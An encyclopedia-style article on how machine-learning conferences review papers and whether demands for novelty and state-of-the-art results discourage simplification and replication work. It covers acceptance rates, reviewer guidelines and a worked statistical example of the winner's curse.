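# Reviewer demands for novelty and state-of-the-art results at machine-learning conferences, and their effect on simplification and replication work

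## How machine-learning conferences choose papers, and what the complaint is

Machine learning is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that learn from data instead of following rules someone wrote by hand. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences, unlike researchers in most sciences, who publish in journals. Three general conferences are especially prestigious: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Each meets once a year, asks for complete papers, has other researchers review them, and accepts roughly a quarter.

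Many researchers complain that a typical reviewer wants a new method that beats every earlier score, and has little interest in a paper that simplifies an existing method, retests a published result or explains why something works. Whether they are right depends partly on how a conference decides which papers to accept.

### From submission to decision

The 2026 round of NeurIPS is a fair example. Full papers were due on 6 May. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers, a paper could have up to nine pages of main text and could not carry its authors' names. Reviewing is double-blind, so authors never learn who reviewed their paper, and reviewers must not try to find out who wrote it. The rules do allow a version with names on it to be online already. Authors also chose a contribution type. The organisers expected most to pick "General"; the other choices were theory, use-inspired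 work, early ideas with preliminary results, and negative results.

Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to read, and the organisers considered those bids when assigning papers. Reviewing runs through OpenReview, a website that several conferences use. NeurIPS gave reviewers from 29 May to 25 June for both its main track and its evaluations track. Each reviewer wrote a report and gave marks from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality, plus an overall mark from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a mark for their own confidence.

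The area chair, a senior reviewer, then weighs the reviews, recommends a decision and explains it in a written summary called the meta-review. In *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the NeurIPS organisers told area chairs that their judgement "largely determines our program". That year, NeurIPS tried having area chairs draft the meta-review before the authors had replied. In this draft, the area chair told the authors that their paper was heading for rejection, listed the questions they had to answer for it to be accepted, or, for a few papers, asked only for small clarifications.

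Authors had five days to respond and could write up to 10,000 characters for each review. They could report new results but could not upload a new version of the paper. Authors, reviewers and the area chair then discussed the paper for a week, and the reviewers and area chair continued for another week without the authors. The area chair revised the meta-review, made the decision and discussed it with a senior area chair, whose job is to keep standards consistent. An area chair may overrule reviewers who all agree, but must then give the authors a justification as thorough as a full review. Authors were due to hear the outcome on 24 September, twenty weeks after the deadline.

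ICLR follows much the same order, but its discussion is more open. Under its 2027 author guidelines, authors may revise the paper itself during the discussion, and anyone with an OpenReview login may comment under their own name.

For *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) recorded reviewers' scores at ICLR 2024 and 2025 before and after authors responded to the reviews. Most submissions had four reviewers. In 2025, 75% of the scores stayed the same, 23% rose and 1% fell. Even fewer changed in 2024. The changes clustered around the borderline, where they matter most, and nearly a fifth of the papers ranked in the top 30% before the response were no longer there afterwards. So a reviewer's first score usually stands, but a good reply can get a borderline paper accepted. Chance also affects the outcome, since a different set of reviewers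 may decide differently on the same paper.

### How many papers get in, and what hangs on it

ICML (2026) reported accepting 6,552 of 24,661 main-track submissions, or 26.6%. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,290 of 21,575, or 24.5%. In its retrospective on the 2026 round, ICLR reported accepting 5,355 of 19,525, or 27.4%.

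That last percentage depends on which papers are counted, so two studies of the same conference can correctly report quite different acceptance rates. Authors withdrew 5,042 of the ICLR papers, many presumably after seeing their reviews, and the organisers removed several hundred more for breaking the rules. Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, 38.9% were accepted.

NeurIPS submissions grew from 1,838 in 2015 to 9,467 in 2020, according to *nips statistics*, a page on the conference-data site Paper Copilot. This growth affects who reviews the papers. ICLR needed 18,054 reviewers in 2026, and its chairs, explaining the submission policies for 2027, warned that early-career researchers may lack the expertise to spot common mistakes in experiments or to judge how significant and novel a finding is. In response, they limited each author to 20 submissions, or one if the author has never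 published at a major venue.

Authors put up with all this because conference papers count toward their careers as journal articles do for biologists or economists. The ICLR chairs acknowledged that institutions consider publications when they award jobs, tenure, grants and computing power, since the true impact of a piece of work often becomes clear only years later. Kargaran and colleagues note that conference papers carry more weight than journal papers in computer science generally. ICLR's list of venues that qualify an author to review has nineteen conferences and six journals. NeurIPS (2026) even gave a place at its December meeting to 88 papers that journals had already accepted, for "increased visibility".

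### Which reviews the public can read

Conferences differ in what they publish, which limits how far the complaint can be checked against actual reviews. ICLR releases everything, including the reviews of rejected and withdrawn papers, and restores the authors' names at the end. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* covers ratings for 19,814 submissions. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but those of a rejected paper only if its authors ask within two weeks of the decision. Few authors ask. For 2025, Paper Copilot lists 5,275 accepted NeurIPS papers and 251 rejected ones, about 1.5% of the papers that did not get in. ICML's public record for 2025 is also mostly accepted papers. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* lists 3,260 accepted papers and 162 rejected ones, out of 12,107 submissions.

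Neumann (2025), in *The Best Rejected Papers*, points out that this biases any dataset built from NeurIPS reviews. Even if reviewers praise the novelty of most accepted papers, that doesn't show that novelty decides the outcome, because they might praise the novelty of rejected papers just as often. Checking this requires reviews of rejected papers, and the few hundred that authors chose to publish are unlikely to be typical, since authors who think the reviewers got it wrong have more reason to publish them. For this reason, Neumann's best-known example comes from ICLR. It is RoBERTa, a language model whose paper ICLR rejected in 2020 and which other papers have since cited more than 20,000 times.

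Most of the statistical evidence on reviewing therefore comes from one conference, ICLR, whose own record has gaps. OpenReview displays only the latest version of each review, so researchers who want the original scores have to save them before reviewers revise them, as Kargaran and colleagues did. In the 2026 round, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and leaked the identities of authors and reviewers. The chairs then reset every score to its value before the author response and brought in new area chairs, so scores from that year do not reflect the discussion the way earlier ones do.

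### The terms

The examples in this table all concern one imaginary task, in which a program has to name the animal in a photograph.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed task and dataset with a scoring rule, used to compare methods | 10,000 animal photographs; the score is the share a program names correctly |
| State of the art (SOTA) | The best result published so far on a given benchmark | The best published score is 91%, and a team now reports 92% |
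| Novelty | How far a paper's contribution differs from earlier work; review forms often call it originality | The team's program uses a kind of network that nobody had tried before |
| Baseline | An existing method that a new one is compared with | The team runs last year's standard network on the same photographs |
| Ablation | An experiment that removes one part of a method to measure what that part contributes | Without its new layer the program still scores 91.9%, so the layer adds little |
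| Simplification work | Research showing that a simpler or better-tuned existing method does as well as a more complicated one | With better settings, last year's network reaches 92% too |
| Reproduction | Running the original authors' code and data again to see whether the reported numbers return | A second lab downloads the team's code and gets 92% |
| Replication | Testing a published claim again with new code, data or settings | A third lab writes its own code, takes new photographs and checks whether the new network still wins |
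| Negative result | A finding that something does not work or does not hold as believed | Adding cartoon animals to the training data, a popular trick, turns out not to help |

Novelty is an ambiguous criterion because it can refer to a paper's method or to its finding. The lab that retuned last year's network has no new method to offer, but it has shown for the first time that the field could do without the new network. The ICLR chairs wrote that reviewing judges whether a paper's claims are correct and whether its finding is "new, unexpected, and important", and they called the second judgement entirely subjective. A finding can be new in that sense without a new algorithm, so a reviewer who writes "limited novelty" could mean that either the method or the finding is not new enough.

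Reviewers ask for baselines and ablations to find out whether a gain is real, which is also an aim of simplification work. Such a request doesn't show that a reviewer wants high benchmark scores. The NeurIPS handbook gives a missing critical baseline as an example of something an area chair may fairly insist on.

### Three claims in one complaint

*My Criteria for Reviewing Papers* (Jang, 2020) is an early and fairly even-handed statement of the complaint. Jang, who had by then reviewed for more than ten conferences and workshops, wrote that reviewers commonly demand both a new algorithm and a state-of-the-art result, and that some dismiss papers without new methods or elaborate mathematics as trivial. Jang also reported that some reviewers attack the chasing of benchmark scores as uncreative. The post lists five papers that Jang admired although they neither proposed an algorithm nor set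 a record. One of them, *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found inconsistent experimental methods across several years of papers that prestigious conferences had accepted. Jang's rule was to accept any paper that was correct and taught the reader something, even if its method performed worse than earlier ones, provided the authors analysed why.

People who make the complaint usually run three claims together:

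1. Reviewers reward novelty and benchmark gains.
2. Reviewers reject simplification and replication work because it lacks them.
3. The field ends up with less useful knowledge than it would have under other criteria.

Some of these claims could be true without the others. Reviewers might favor new methods and still welcome a good replication. Or they might reject replications while other venues publish them, with little harm done.

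To show that reviewers reward novelty and high scores, one would want evidence that papers they call novel, or that report a record, are accepted more often than other equally sound papers. Quoting a review form is not enough, because reviewers may ignore it. It is hard to compare equally sound papers, because a strong team may well have both newer ideas and more careful experiments, and a reviewer who likes a paper may rate it higher on everything. An experiment would avoid this problem by giving reviewers two versions of the same paper, identical except that one reports a record and the other falls just short.

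The claim about rejection is hard to establish from anecdotes. NeurIPS rejects about three in four submissions overall, and Jang described the decisions as "something of a weighted dice roll", so a list of good replication papers that conferences turned down is weak evidence by itself. Testing the claim requires comparing those papers with others of similar quality and finding out whether reviewers objected to the lack of a new method or to thin experiments. The meta-review is the best place to find the reasons, because the area chair has to explain the decision there. Even a complete archive of reviews would omit researchers who never start a replication because they expect it to be rejected, so studying them requires surveys.

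Showing that review criteria harm the field requires evidence from outside the review process. If careful re-tests found that many published gains disappear against a well-tuned baseline, that would show that conferences accept unreliable results, but not that a preference for novelty is the cause. Jang admitted that he understood only about a quarter of papers from reading them, and that he spent a few hours on work that had taken the authors tens or hundreds, so weak experiments could get past even reviewers who cared only about correctness. Testing whether the criteria are to blame would require comparing venues that use different ones, to see which venues' papers have more reliable results and are more useful to other researchers.

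## The arguments for and against rewarding novelty and benchmark gains

Reviewers have a few hours for each paper and can recommend only about one in four, so they need criteria that are easy to apply, such as novelty and benchmark gains. Defenders argue that these criteria save readers' time and that benchmark scores helped machine learning advance unusually fast. Critics reply that a new method may set a record because of luck or because a competing method was badly tuned, and that researchers get little credit for discovering this.

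### Scarce places and scarce attention

Nobody can read everything that the big conferences accept, and a paper that repeats what its readers already know takes up time they could have spent on another. *Negative Results in Computer Vision* (Borji, 2017) reviews the arguments about publishing failures in that field. Borji thinks digital publication has removed the old worry about page space, but that good papers still become harder to find as the number of papers grows. Boulesteix and Eugster (2018), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, want more papers that compare existing methods, yet they admit that most researchers, themselves included, probably have more ideas that disappoint than ideas that work, so publishing every failure would be impossible and dull.

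A paper can be worthwhile without a new method. Borji would judge a study by how much it adds to what people already know, whichever way the result came out. A paper reporting that a network fails to learn after 10 passes through its training data instead of 100 would add little. But it was worth knowing, in 2015, that the best image-captioning programs lost to one that copied the caption of the most similar picture. Boulesteix and Eugster suggest collecting failures in large comparison studies, so that readers don't face a separate paper for each.

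A preference for new methods does not keep the literature tidy either. Boulesteix and Eugster describe how, over twelve years, hundreds of papers each introduced a new method for predicting patients' outcomes from gene-activity data. Almost all claimed that their method beat the existing ones, so a doctor looking for the best method would have learned little from them.

Rewarding novelty might still be justified, because fewer researchers would risk an untried idea if a safe repetition earned the same credit. The University of Michigan School of Information reports in *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* on a study in which journal reviewing favored novel work that was well connected to earlier literature. The researchers think this encourages exploration. But *How should novelty be valued in science?* argues from the sociology of science that too much weight on novelty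 could slow progress, and that reviewers should look for predictive power instead. Neither source is about machine-learning conferences, so they don't show which effect is larger there.

### What benchmarks did for the field

The case for benchmark scores is stronger, because defenders can point to what AI research was like without them. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes that history using interviews, archives and publication counts. From the 1960s, the American defense research agency, DARPA, gave a few elite groups millions of dollars a year with few conditions. Researchers demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as moving simulated blocks, and seldom showed that the same methods worked on harder ones. Some funding officials lacked the expertise to judge the work, and watched the speakers' body language and nervousness instead.

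In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a competition. Teams would build programs to transcribe speech, and DARPA would score them on recordings the teams had never seen. The winner would get the grant, but every team had to share its methods. The first contest, in 1987, was between a system that followed hand-written rules and one that used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that theory-minded linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly that year and decisively the next.

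In speech recognition, counting correctly transcribed words settled an argument that years of debate had not, and the result contradicted much expert opinion. Reviewers who relied on their own sense of what was interesting would presumably have favored the rule-based systems.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with over 10% lower error than any competitor. Koch and Peterson describe its design as nearly identical to that of a 1989 network. Its creators had added a way to train it on graphics cards, which let them make it far bigger. A reviewer who insisted on a new architecture would have had grounds to reject AlexNet despite a score that strongly favored acceptance, so demands for novelty and demands for high scores can favor different papers. According to Koch and Peterson, record scores gradually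 replaced theoretical novelty as a necessary, though not sufficient, condition for acceptance at the main venues. This historian's judgement needs to be checked against actual acceptance decisions.

Benchmark scores also help researchers judge work by people they don't know. Natural language processing researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered conferences where "everybody knew each other", and some saw benchmarks as a way to keep track of progress once the field had grown too large for that. Large conferences now have the same problem, and scores let a reviewer who doesn't know a research topic compare a paper's result with the previous best.

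In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician Donoho (2023) suggests why this speeds up research. Donoho names three practices: researchers share their data, share code that others can run unchanged, and compete on a common task with a public leaderboard. With all three, anyone in a field can rerun another lab's experiment within minutes, change something and see whether the score goes up, and other labs will do the same to the result. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility" and thinks machine learning could not have advanced so far in a decade without it. If one practice is missing, the cycle stops. Netflix's $1 million challenge, for example, had data and a leaderboard, but the teams did not widely share their code, so others couldn't build on it.

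Critics can accept nearly all of this. Donoho defends the whole system but warns that in a close competition the winning method may be "a set of random tweaks with no rhyme or reason". Other researchers then have to determine which advances are lasting and which were lucky. Shared code is not enough for this, because rerunning it will give the same number even if the gain was a fluke.

Still, benchmark competition has an impressive record. Statisticians advise locking test data away, because people who keep checking their answers against it will eventually fit their methods to it. Machine-learning researchers instead put their test data online and competed on it for years. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, similarly describes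 modern AI as the product of performance-driven trial and error, without the theoretical understanding that usually comes before reliable technology.

Koch and Peterson think the field sacrificed breadth for speed. After 2013, research on neural networks grew rapidly while research on other methods stagnated. When a prestigious publication requires a record benchmark score, the safest plan is to make a small change to the current best method. Reporting also narrowed, as tables of final accuracy largely replaced learning curves, which show how accuracy grows with the amount of training data. The tables don't show which method needs less data.

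It is hard to say how much reviewers contributed to this monoculture, since Koch and Peterson also blame cheap graphics chips and money from Google and Facebook. They say it is impossible to answer whether such a monoculture is better or worse at producing knowledge. Donoho thinks other methods would have improved in much the same way with the same investment, but Koch and Peterson think those methods could not have used graphics chips and large datasets as well. If Donoho is right, an early win on one leaderboard may have diverted the field from equally good methods. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) supports that worry by arguing that many factors besides merit determine which method looks best.

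Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, blame poor reviewing and a lack of leadership for what they call SOTA-chasing. They argue that it crowds out work with other disciplines and collaboration between rivals, and that inflated claims could bring on another "AI winter", a collapse in funding like that of the late 1980s. More than four years later, funding has not collapsed, but it is harder to check whether SOTA-chasing has reduced collaboration.

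### Simple ideas and unexplained gains

Some critics accept novelty as a criterion but think reviewers misunderstand it. In *Novelty in Science*, a guide for reviewers, the computer-vision researcher Black (2022) says they regularly mistake complexity, difficulty and technicality for novelty. Reviewers often object that a paper changes only one term in the loss, the formula a network learns to minimize. Black replies that if nobody had thought of changing that term, the idea is new, and the inventive part was realizing that a small change could have a big effect. Black also argues that good ideas look obvious once someone has explained them, so reviewers should try to imagine the field before the idea existed. Black counts a new use for an old method as potentially novel, and says that replacing a complex algorithm with a simple one provides insight. Black's students have concluded from their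 reviews that they should make their ideas look more complicated.

Black admits that reviewers struggle to tell a simple idea from a trivial one. According to the guide, a simple idea that beats the state of the art is most likely not trivial. A benchmark gain can therefore protect simple work from a reviewer who wants complexity. This defense is weaker for a paper showing that a well-tuned old network only matches the state of the art, and it does not help a replication that gets the same result as the original experiment.

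In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) worry more about papers that do report a gain. They write that reviewers value technical novelty highly and that authors, perhaps to satisfy them, propose several changes at once without running ablations. Sometimes a single change or better tuning produced the whole gain. Readers then think the authors did more work than they did, and copy changes that do nothing.

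They advise reviewers to ask, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" Suppose one team tries three ideas, finds that only one improves results, and reports the other two as negative results. A second team combines all three, gets the same improvement, and never checks which idea was responsible. The second team did a worse job, but a reviewer who counts new ideas will prefer its paper.

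Lipton and Steinhardt take the objections to their standards seriously. A fast, messy process may find good methods sooner than a careful one. The AlexNet paper combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them later turned out to be unnecessary, but the result was so significant and the experiments so expensive that waiting for ablations was perhaps not worth it. High standards could also block odd, original ideas, or make publishing as slow as in economics, where one paper can take years. And perhaps the people who invent methods need not also explain why they work.

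They answer that the extra experiments often take only a few days, and that many of the papers behind deep learning's success were careful studies of how to train networks, such as comparisons of ways to search for good settings. They would also rather see an important idea published than have it wait for a perfect paper. Of the objections, the point about specialization seems strongest to me on its face, but it depends on researchers who check others' results having somewhere to publish.

 

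Bowers studies how far neural networks resemble human minds. Bowers's group submitted papers showing that particular models fail in ways that undermine published conclusions. Bowers says editors usually did not dispute the findings but objected that the group had not solved the problem, or that some other model might succeed. Bowers replies that refuting a published conclusion is a contribution in itself and shouldn't require refuting every model that anyone might build. One decision Bowers quotes is a less clear example, because the ICML editor wrote that a solution was "not necessary for acceptance" and asked for a more thorough investigation, which is a fair thing to ask of an experimental paper.

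### Whether users will find out anyway

A defender of the criteria can admit that some published gains are false and still think the false ones do little harm, because other researchers will adopt the methods that matter, find out whether they work, and forget the rest. Koch and Peterson describe much of science as working this way, with a few reviewers letting a claim through and the field then deciding its worth by using or ignoring it.

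This works less well when failures stay private. A researcher who tries a new method, sees no gain and goes back to the old one may never write it up, so the next lab repeats the failed attempt. Boulesteix and Eugster also doubt that the methods that spread are always the best, because a famous author, a prestigious journal or convenient software can help a method spread. They ask readers to imagine medical journals that published small early trials of new treatments but rejected the large later ones.

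They want "neutral comparison studies" instead. The main purpose of such a study is to compare methods rather than introduce one, its authors have no particular stake in the outcome, and they choose the data, methods and measures on rational grounds. People who have just invented a method rarely meet these conditions, and they can bias a comparison without being dishonest. They may report the dataset on which their method does best, or develop it on the same data they use to test it. If their own program scores badly, they look for the bug, but if a rival's does, they may just record the score.

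Many neutral studies use no more than 10 to 15 datasets, which is probably too few when performance varies so much between datasets, and two good studies may disagree. Boulesteix and Eugster conclude that the field needs several comparisons of the same methods, which a reviewer looking for novelty would call redundant. Borji notes that reviewers may find a replication boring if the original result holds, and may suspect the replicator of making a mistake if it doesn't. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (2025) proposes a separate track for such work.

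### How a field can select luck

Honest researchers can produce a false record. Suppose 20 groups each make a different change to the same standard method, and none of the changes affects performance. Each group measures its gain with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5 points. About two-thirds of the groups will then see a gain or loss of less than half a point, and the average over all groups will be close to zero.

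The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best apparent gain averages 1.87 × 0.5, or about 0.93 points. If a gain above 0.8 points is enough to impress reviewers, each group has a 5.5% chance of getting one. The chance that all 20 groups miss is 0.945²⁰, or 32%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 68%.

If only that group submits a paper, its reviewers have no way of knowing about the other 19. When an independent lab tests the winner again on fresh data, the expected gain is zero, and half of such tests will find the new method worse than the old one. (The sums assume that the groups' errors are independent. If every group compared its method with the same run of the baseline, the errors would overlap and the best gain would be somewhat smaller on average.)

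Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Sculley and others borrowed the phrase in 2018 to argue that experimental rigor in machine learning had not kept pace with reported progress. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) nevertheless recommend competitions as the best way to evaluate generative AI. Organizers can keep the test data hidden and score every entry the same way, which removes many of the biases that Boulesteix and Eugster describe. But the best of 20 entries may still have won partly by luck, so someone has to test it again.

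A single lab can fool itself in the same way by trying 20 variants and keeping the best. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer's *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studies this problem when researchers choose a method's settings by a noisy score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, finds it in the search for good language-model prompts. When researchers reuse test questions to guide the search, the winning prompt's score may not match its performance on new questions.

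#### More runs and fairer baselines

Some of the error comes from random choices during training, such as a network's starting values. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so researchers can measure this error by training again with other seeds. But Trosten says in *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research* that researchers typically evaluate new methods using a single training run.

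If all the error in the example came from seeds, averaging four runs would halve it. The best apparent gain would drop to 0.47 points, and the chance of a gain above 0.8 points would drop to 1.4%. But if each group ran four seeds and reported only its best run against a fixed baseline score, the top result would be the best of 80 runs, and the chance of a gain above 0.8 would rise to 99%. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) suggests that competitive pressure may lead researchers to publish their best run instead of the average. Running more seeds also doesn't reduce the random error from the choice of test data. If that error accounted for half of the variance, averaging four runs would still leave a 35% chance of a false gain above 0.8.

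An unfair baseline causes a different problem. Suppose the groups tune their own methods carefully but run the standard method on its default settings, which lowers its score by half a point. Every group can then expect a gain of half a point from a change that does nothing.

| What the 20 groups do | Average best apparent gain | Chance of at least one gain above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, well-tuned baseline | 0.93 | 68% |
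| Average of four runs, well-tuned baseline | 0.47 | 1.4% |
| Best of four runs, well-tuned baseline | 1.21 | 99% |
| One run each, baseline half a point too low | 1.43 | 99.8% |
| Average of four runs, baseline half a point too low | 0.97 | 91% |

In every row the true gain over a well-tuned baseline is zero. With a weak baseline, more runs only make the groups more certain of a false result. An independent lab that used the same weak baseline would find the half-point gain again and report a successful replication. It would discover the mistake only if it tuned both methods equally well. *Show Your Work* (2019) warns that more intensive tuning alone can produce an improvement. *Trustworthy Model Evaluation on a Budget* finds that errors in setting up ablations can also lead researchers to credit the wrong component.

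#### When some methods do work

The example understates the value of benchmarks, because new methods sometimes are real improvements. Suppose instead that the true gains also vary from group to group, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best apparent gain now averages 1.32 points, of which half, 0.66 points, is real. The highest score still exaggerates the gain, but choosing the method that achieved it works much better than choosing one at random. If the standard deviation of the true gains is four times that of the error, about 94% of the winner's apparent gain is real. Benchmark scores are therefore useful for identifying an improvement as large as AlexNet's, but poor for ranking methods a few tenths of a point apart.

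*Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education* (Bauer, Carterette and colleagues, 2023), the report of a seminar on search and recommendation systems, proposes that reviewers judge a study by its hypotheses and its plans for experiments and analysis, and decide before seeing the results. All 20 groups would then have the same chance of acceptance if their plans were equally good, though readers would have to put up with many more null results. *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) suggests a change of attitude instead. It argues that most experiments in the field explore possibilities, but researchers present them as if they confirmed a hypothesis. If presented as exploratory, a record from one of the 20 groups could still be worth publishing as a lead for others to test.

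### What the evidence should show

These arguments make different predictions about reviews, re-tests and venues:

- If luck explains many published gains, small gains should shrink more than large ones when other researchers test them again. If weak baselines are to blame, the original code should return the reported numbers, but the advantage should disappear once someone tunes both methods equally.
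- If Black is right, reviewers should give a simple method lower marks than a complicated one with the same score. A reviewer who cares only about scores would rate them alike.
- Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that inexperienced reviewers are more likely to demand new architectures. If so, that objection should be rarer in reviews by experienced researchers.
- If Bowers's experience is typical, reviewers of critical papers should often accept the finding and still ask for a new method. If the papers simply have thin evidence, the reviews should ask for more experiments.
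- If adoption weeds out bad methods, a method should fall out of use when its gains are false, even if nobody publishes a refutation. If reputation and convenience keep methods alive, some should remain popular long after a careful re-test has gone against them.
- If novelty protects readers from clutter, venues that don't require it should fill up with papers that few people read or cite.

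## What the written reviewing instructions ask for

Conference organizers mostly don't ask for new methods or state-of-the-art results in their published instructions to reviewers. NeurIPS and ICML now define originality broadly enough to include a study of existing methods, and ICLR tells reviewers that a good paper doesn't need state-of-the-art results. But all three still want a paper to contribute something new, and NeurIPS has stricter rules for negative results than for ordinary papers.

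### NeurIPS from 2020 to 2025

In its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), NeurIPS asked reviewers to judge originality by whether a paper's tasks or methods were new, and whether it combined known techniques in a new way. One of the questions about significance was whether the paper advanced the state of the art. But NeurIPS preferred solid papers that explored new territory to papers that advanced the state of the art "only incrementally". It also counted critical analysis as a contribution, such as showing that a popular approach had serious limitations.

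The organizers illustrated the criteria with comments from past reviews. One reviewer praised a paper for working out how quickly gradient descent, an old and very simple algorithm, converges. Another leaned towards rejecting a paper on protein docking, the prediction of how proteins fit together. That paper modestly improved on the state of the art, but the reviewer considered it a fairly straightforward use of an existing technique in a new domain. Although this was only an example, not a rule, a first-time reviewer could easily have concluded from it that a benchmark gain isn't enough without a new method.

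NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2022) kept both questions and added a reminder that combining known techniques "can be valuable!" Reviewers also began to score each paper's contribution, based on the importance of its questions, its originality and its value to other researchers.

NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) defines originality much more broadly. An original paper does not necessarily need "an entirely new method", and new insights from evaluating existing methods, or a gain in efficiency or fairness, are "equally valuable". Reviewers now consider whether a paper advances understanding rather than the state of the art. Those who say a paper lacks novelty are told to name the earlier work.

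By 2025, however, reviewers had to score originality separately. In 2022, a reviewer could let an important question make up for an unoriginal method, since both counted toward a single contribution score. In 2025, a reviewer who skipped the broader definition and took originality to mean a new method would have given a paper without one a low originality score, which the area chair would see. The broader definition therefore helps replication work only if reviewers read it.

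Novelty plays little part in the overall scale for 2025, which describes marks 2 to 6 mostly in terms of impact, evaluation and reproducibility. But a paper with "well-known results" is an example of a strong reject, and a hostile reviewer could apply that phrase to a replication that confirms a famous finding.

### ICLR, ICML and AISTATS

In its guide for 2026 reviewers, ICLR (2025) says the purpose of a review is to decide whether a paper offers enough value to the community and contributes new knowledge. In the guide's answers to common questions, ICLR says that failing to reach state-of-the-art results "does not by itself constitute grounds for rejection". A reviewer could still count it alongside other weaknesses.

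ICLR also reprints a negative review that it considers good, in which the reviewer compares benchmark scores without demanding state-of-the-art results. The paper had proposed a change to a standard method for training programs by trial and error. The reviewer noticed that an older algorithm did better on the video game Pong, and wondered whether it had lost on two simpler tasks only because of poor tuning. The reviewer also objected that most of the results were not statistically significant. These objections might reflect only a concern for reliable findings.

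ICML (2026) defines originality in nearly the same way as NeurIPS. It now asks reviewers for a separate originality mark, whereas the year before they commented on originality in a general field for other strengths and weaknesses. It also tells reviewers to judge soundness apart from impact, because a paper with a modest contribution can still be rigorous. A careful replication should therefore get a good mark for soundness, though this doesn't help its marks for significance or originality.

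The review form for the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics (AISTATS) matches the complaint more closely. AISTATS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) lists a paper whose empirical results are "similar to baselines" as one example of a "not significant" contribution. A reviewer who marks down a simple method for only matching the best complicated one would be following the instructions. Reviewers also grade novelty from "ground-breaking" down to known results, though they must cite earlier publications if they call a paper incremental. The form has a separate field for unconventional contributions, where a sympathetic reviewer can defend a paper that doesn't suit the other fields.

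### A list of bad reasons

Organizers in natural language processing, the study of programs that handle human language, have gone further and listed bad reasons for rejecting a paper. An early list is in *Advice on Reviewing for EMNLP* (2020), from one of the field's main conferences. Later that year, *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?* (Rogers and Augenstein, 2020) tried to explain why reviewers resort to such reasons.

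They think reviewers have an impossible job. To find the best quarter of the submissions, a reviewer may have to decide whether a paper with an incomplete evaluation is better than one with few applications, and there is no correct answer. So reviewers ask an easier question instead, such as whether the paper beats the best published score. A simple method can look like too little work because the typical accepted paper has a sophisticated model.

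Rogers and Augenstein also argue that reviewers are biased against very new ideas, because a paper with clear predecessors and a table of scores is easier to judge. If they are right, reviewers prefer a method that is new but looks familiar to one that is as novel as possible.

The paper's own anonymous reviewers were disappointed that it proposed nothing new, and EMNLP accepted it only for *Findings*, a second-tier publication. Rogers and Augenstein replied that the field already had enough ideas for reform but valued new ideas more than carrying out existing ones. One existing idea was to give reviewers different forms for different kinds of papers, because it makes little sense to judge a reproducibility report on its novelty.

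They went on to write a reviewing guide for ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki (2023), in *ACL’23 Peer Review Policies*, adapted it for the association's main conference. ACL Rolling Review now lists sixteen common objections that reviewers should reconsider before calling them weaknesses. Five of them bear directly on simplification and replication:

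- **The results are not surprising.** Many findings seem obvious afterwards, and nobody may have tested them before.
- **The results are not novel.** A reviewer who has seen the method before must give a reference. Reproductions and analyses deserve a fair hearing even though they repeat earlier work.
- **The results do not beat the latest state of the art.** This doesn't matter unless the authors claim a record, and a paper may improve efficiency or interpretability instead.
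- **The results are negative.** If something fails where people could expect it to work, researchers need to know.
- **The method is too simple.** Simple solutions are preferable, because they are less brittle and easier to use.

Since October 2024, ACL Rolling Review has let authors help enforce this by reporting problems with a review, such as a complaint about novelty that cites no references. The area chair takes these reports into account. But reviewers also give a mark for "excitement", which reflects personal taste and doesn't need explicit reasons, so a reviewer who finds a replication dull can still mark it down. The guide does allow a paper into the main conference even if it doesn't excite the reviewer.

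Alongside the bad objections, ACL Rolling Review lists real problems that reviewers should look for, including badly tuned baselines and reporting the best of an unknown number of trials. Both produced false gains in the example of the 20 groups. A reviewer who follows this advice would check a record score for these problems before rewarding it.

The table sets out the marks that reviewers give, apart from their own confidence, and what the instructions say about a missing record.

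| Instructions | Marks | Is a missing record a reason to reject? |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Overall 1–10 | No explicit rule; advancing the state of the art is one question under significance |
| NeurIPS 2022 | Soundness, presentation and contribution 1–4; overall 1–10 | Same as 2020 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Quality, clarity, significance and originality 1–4; overall 1–6 | No explicit rule; the question about the state of the art is gone |
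| NeurIPS 2026 | Same as 2025 | Not for theory papers; no explicit rule for General papers |
| ICLR 2026 | The guide has four questions that lead to "accept" or "reject" | Not by itself |
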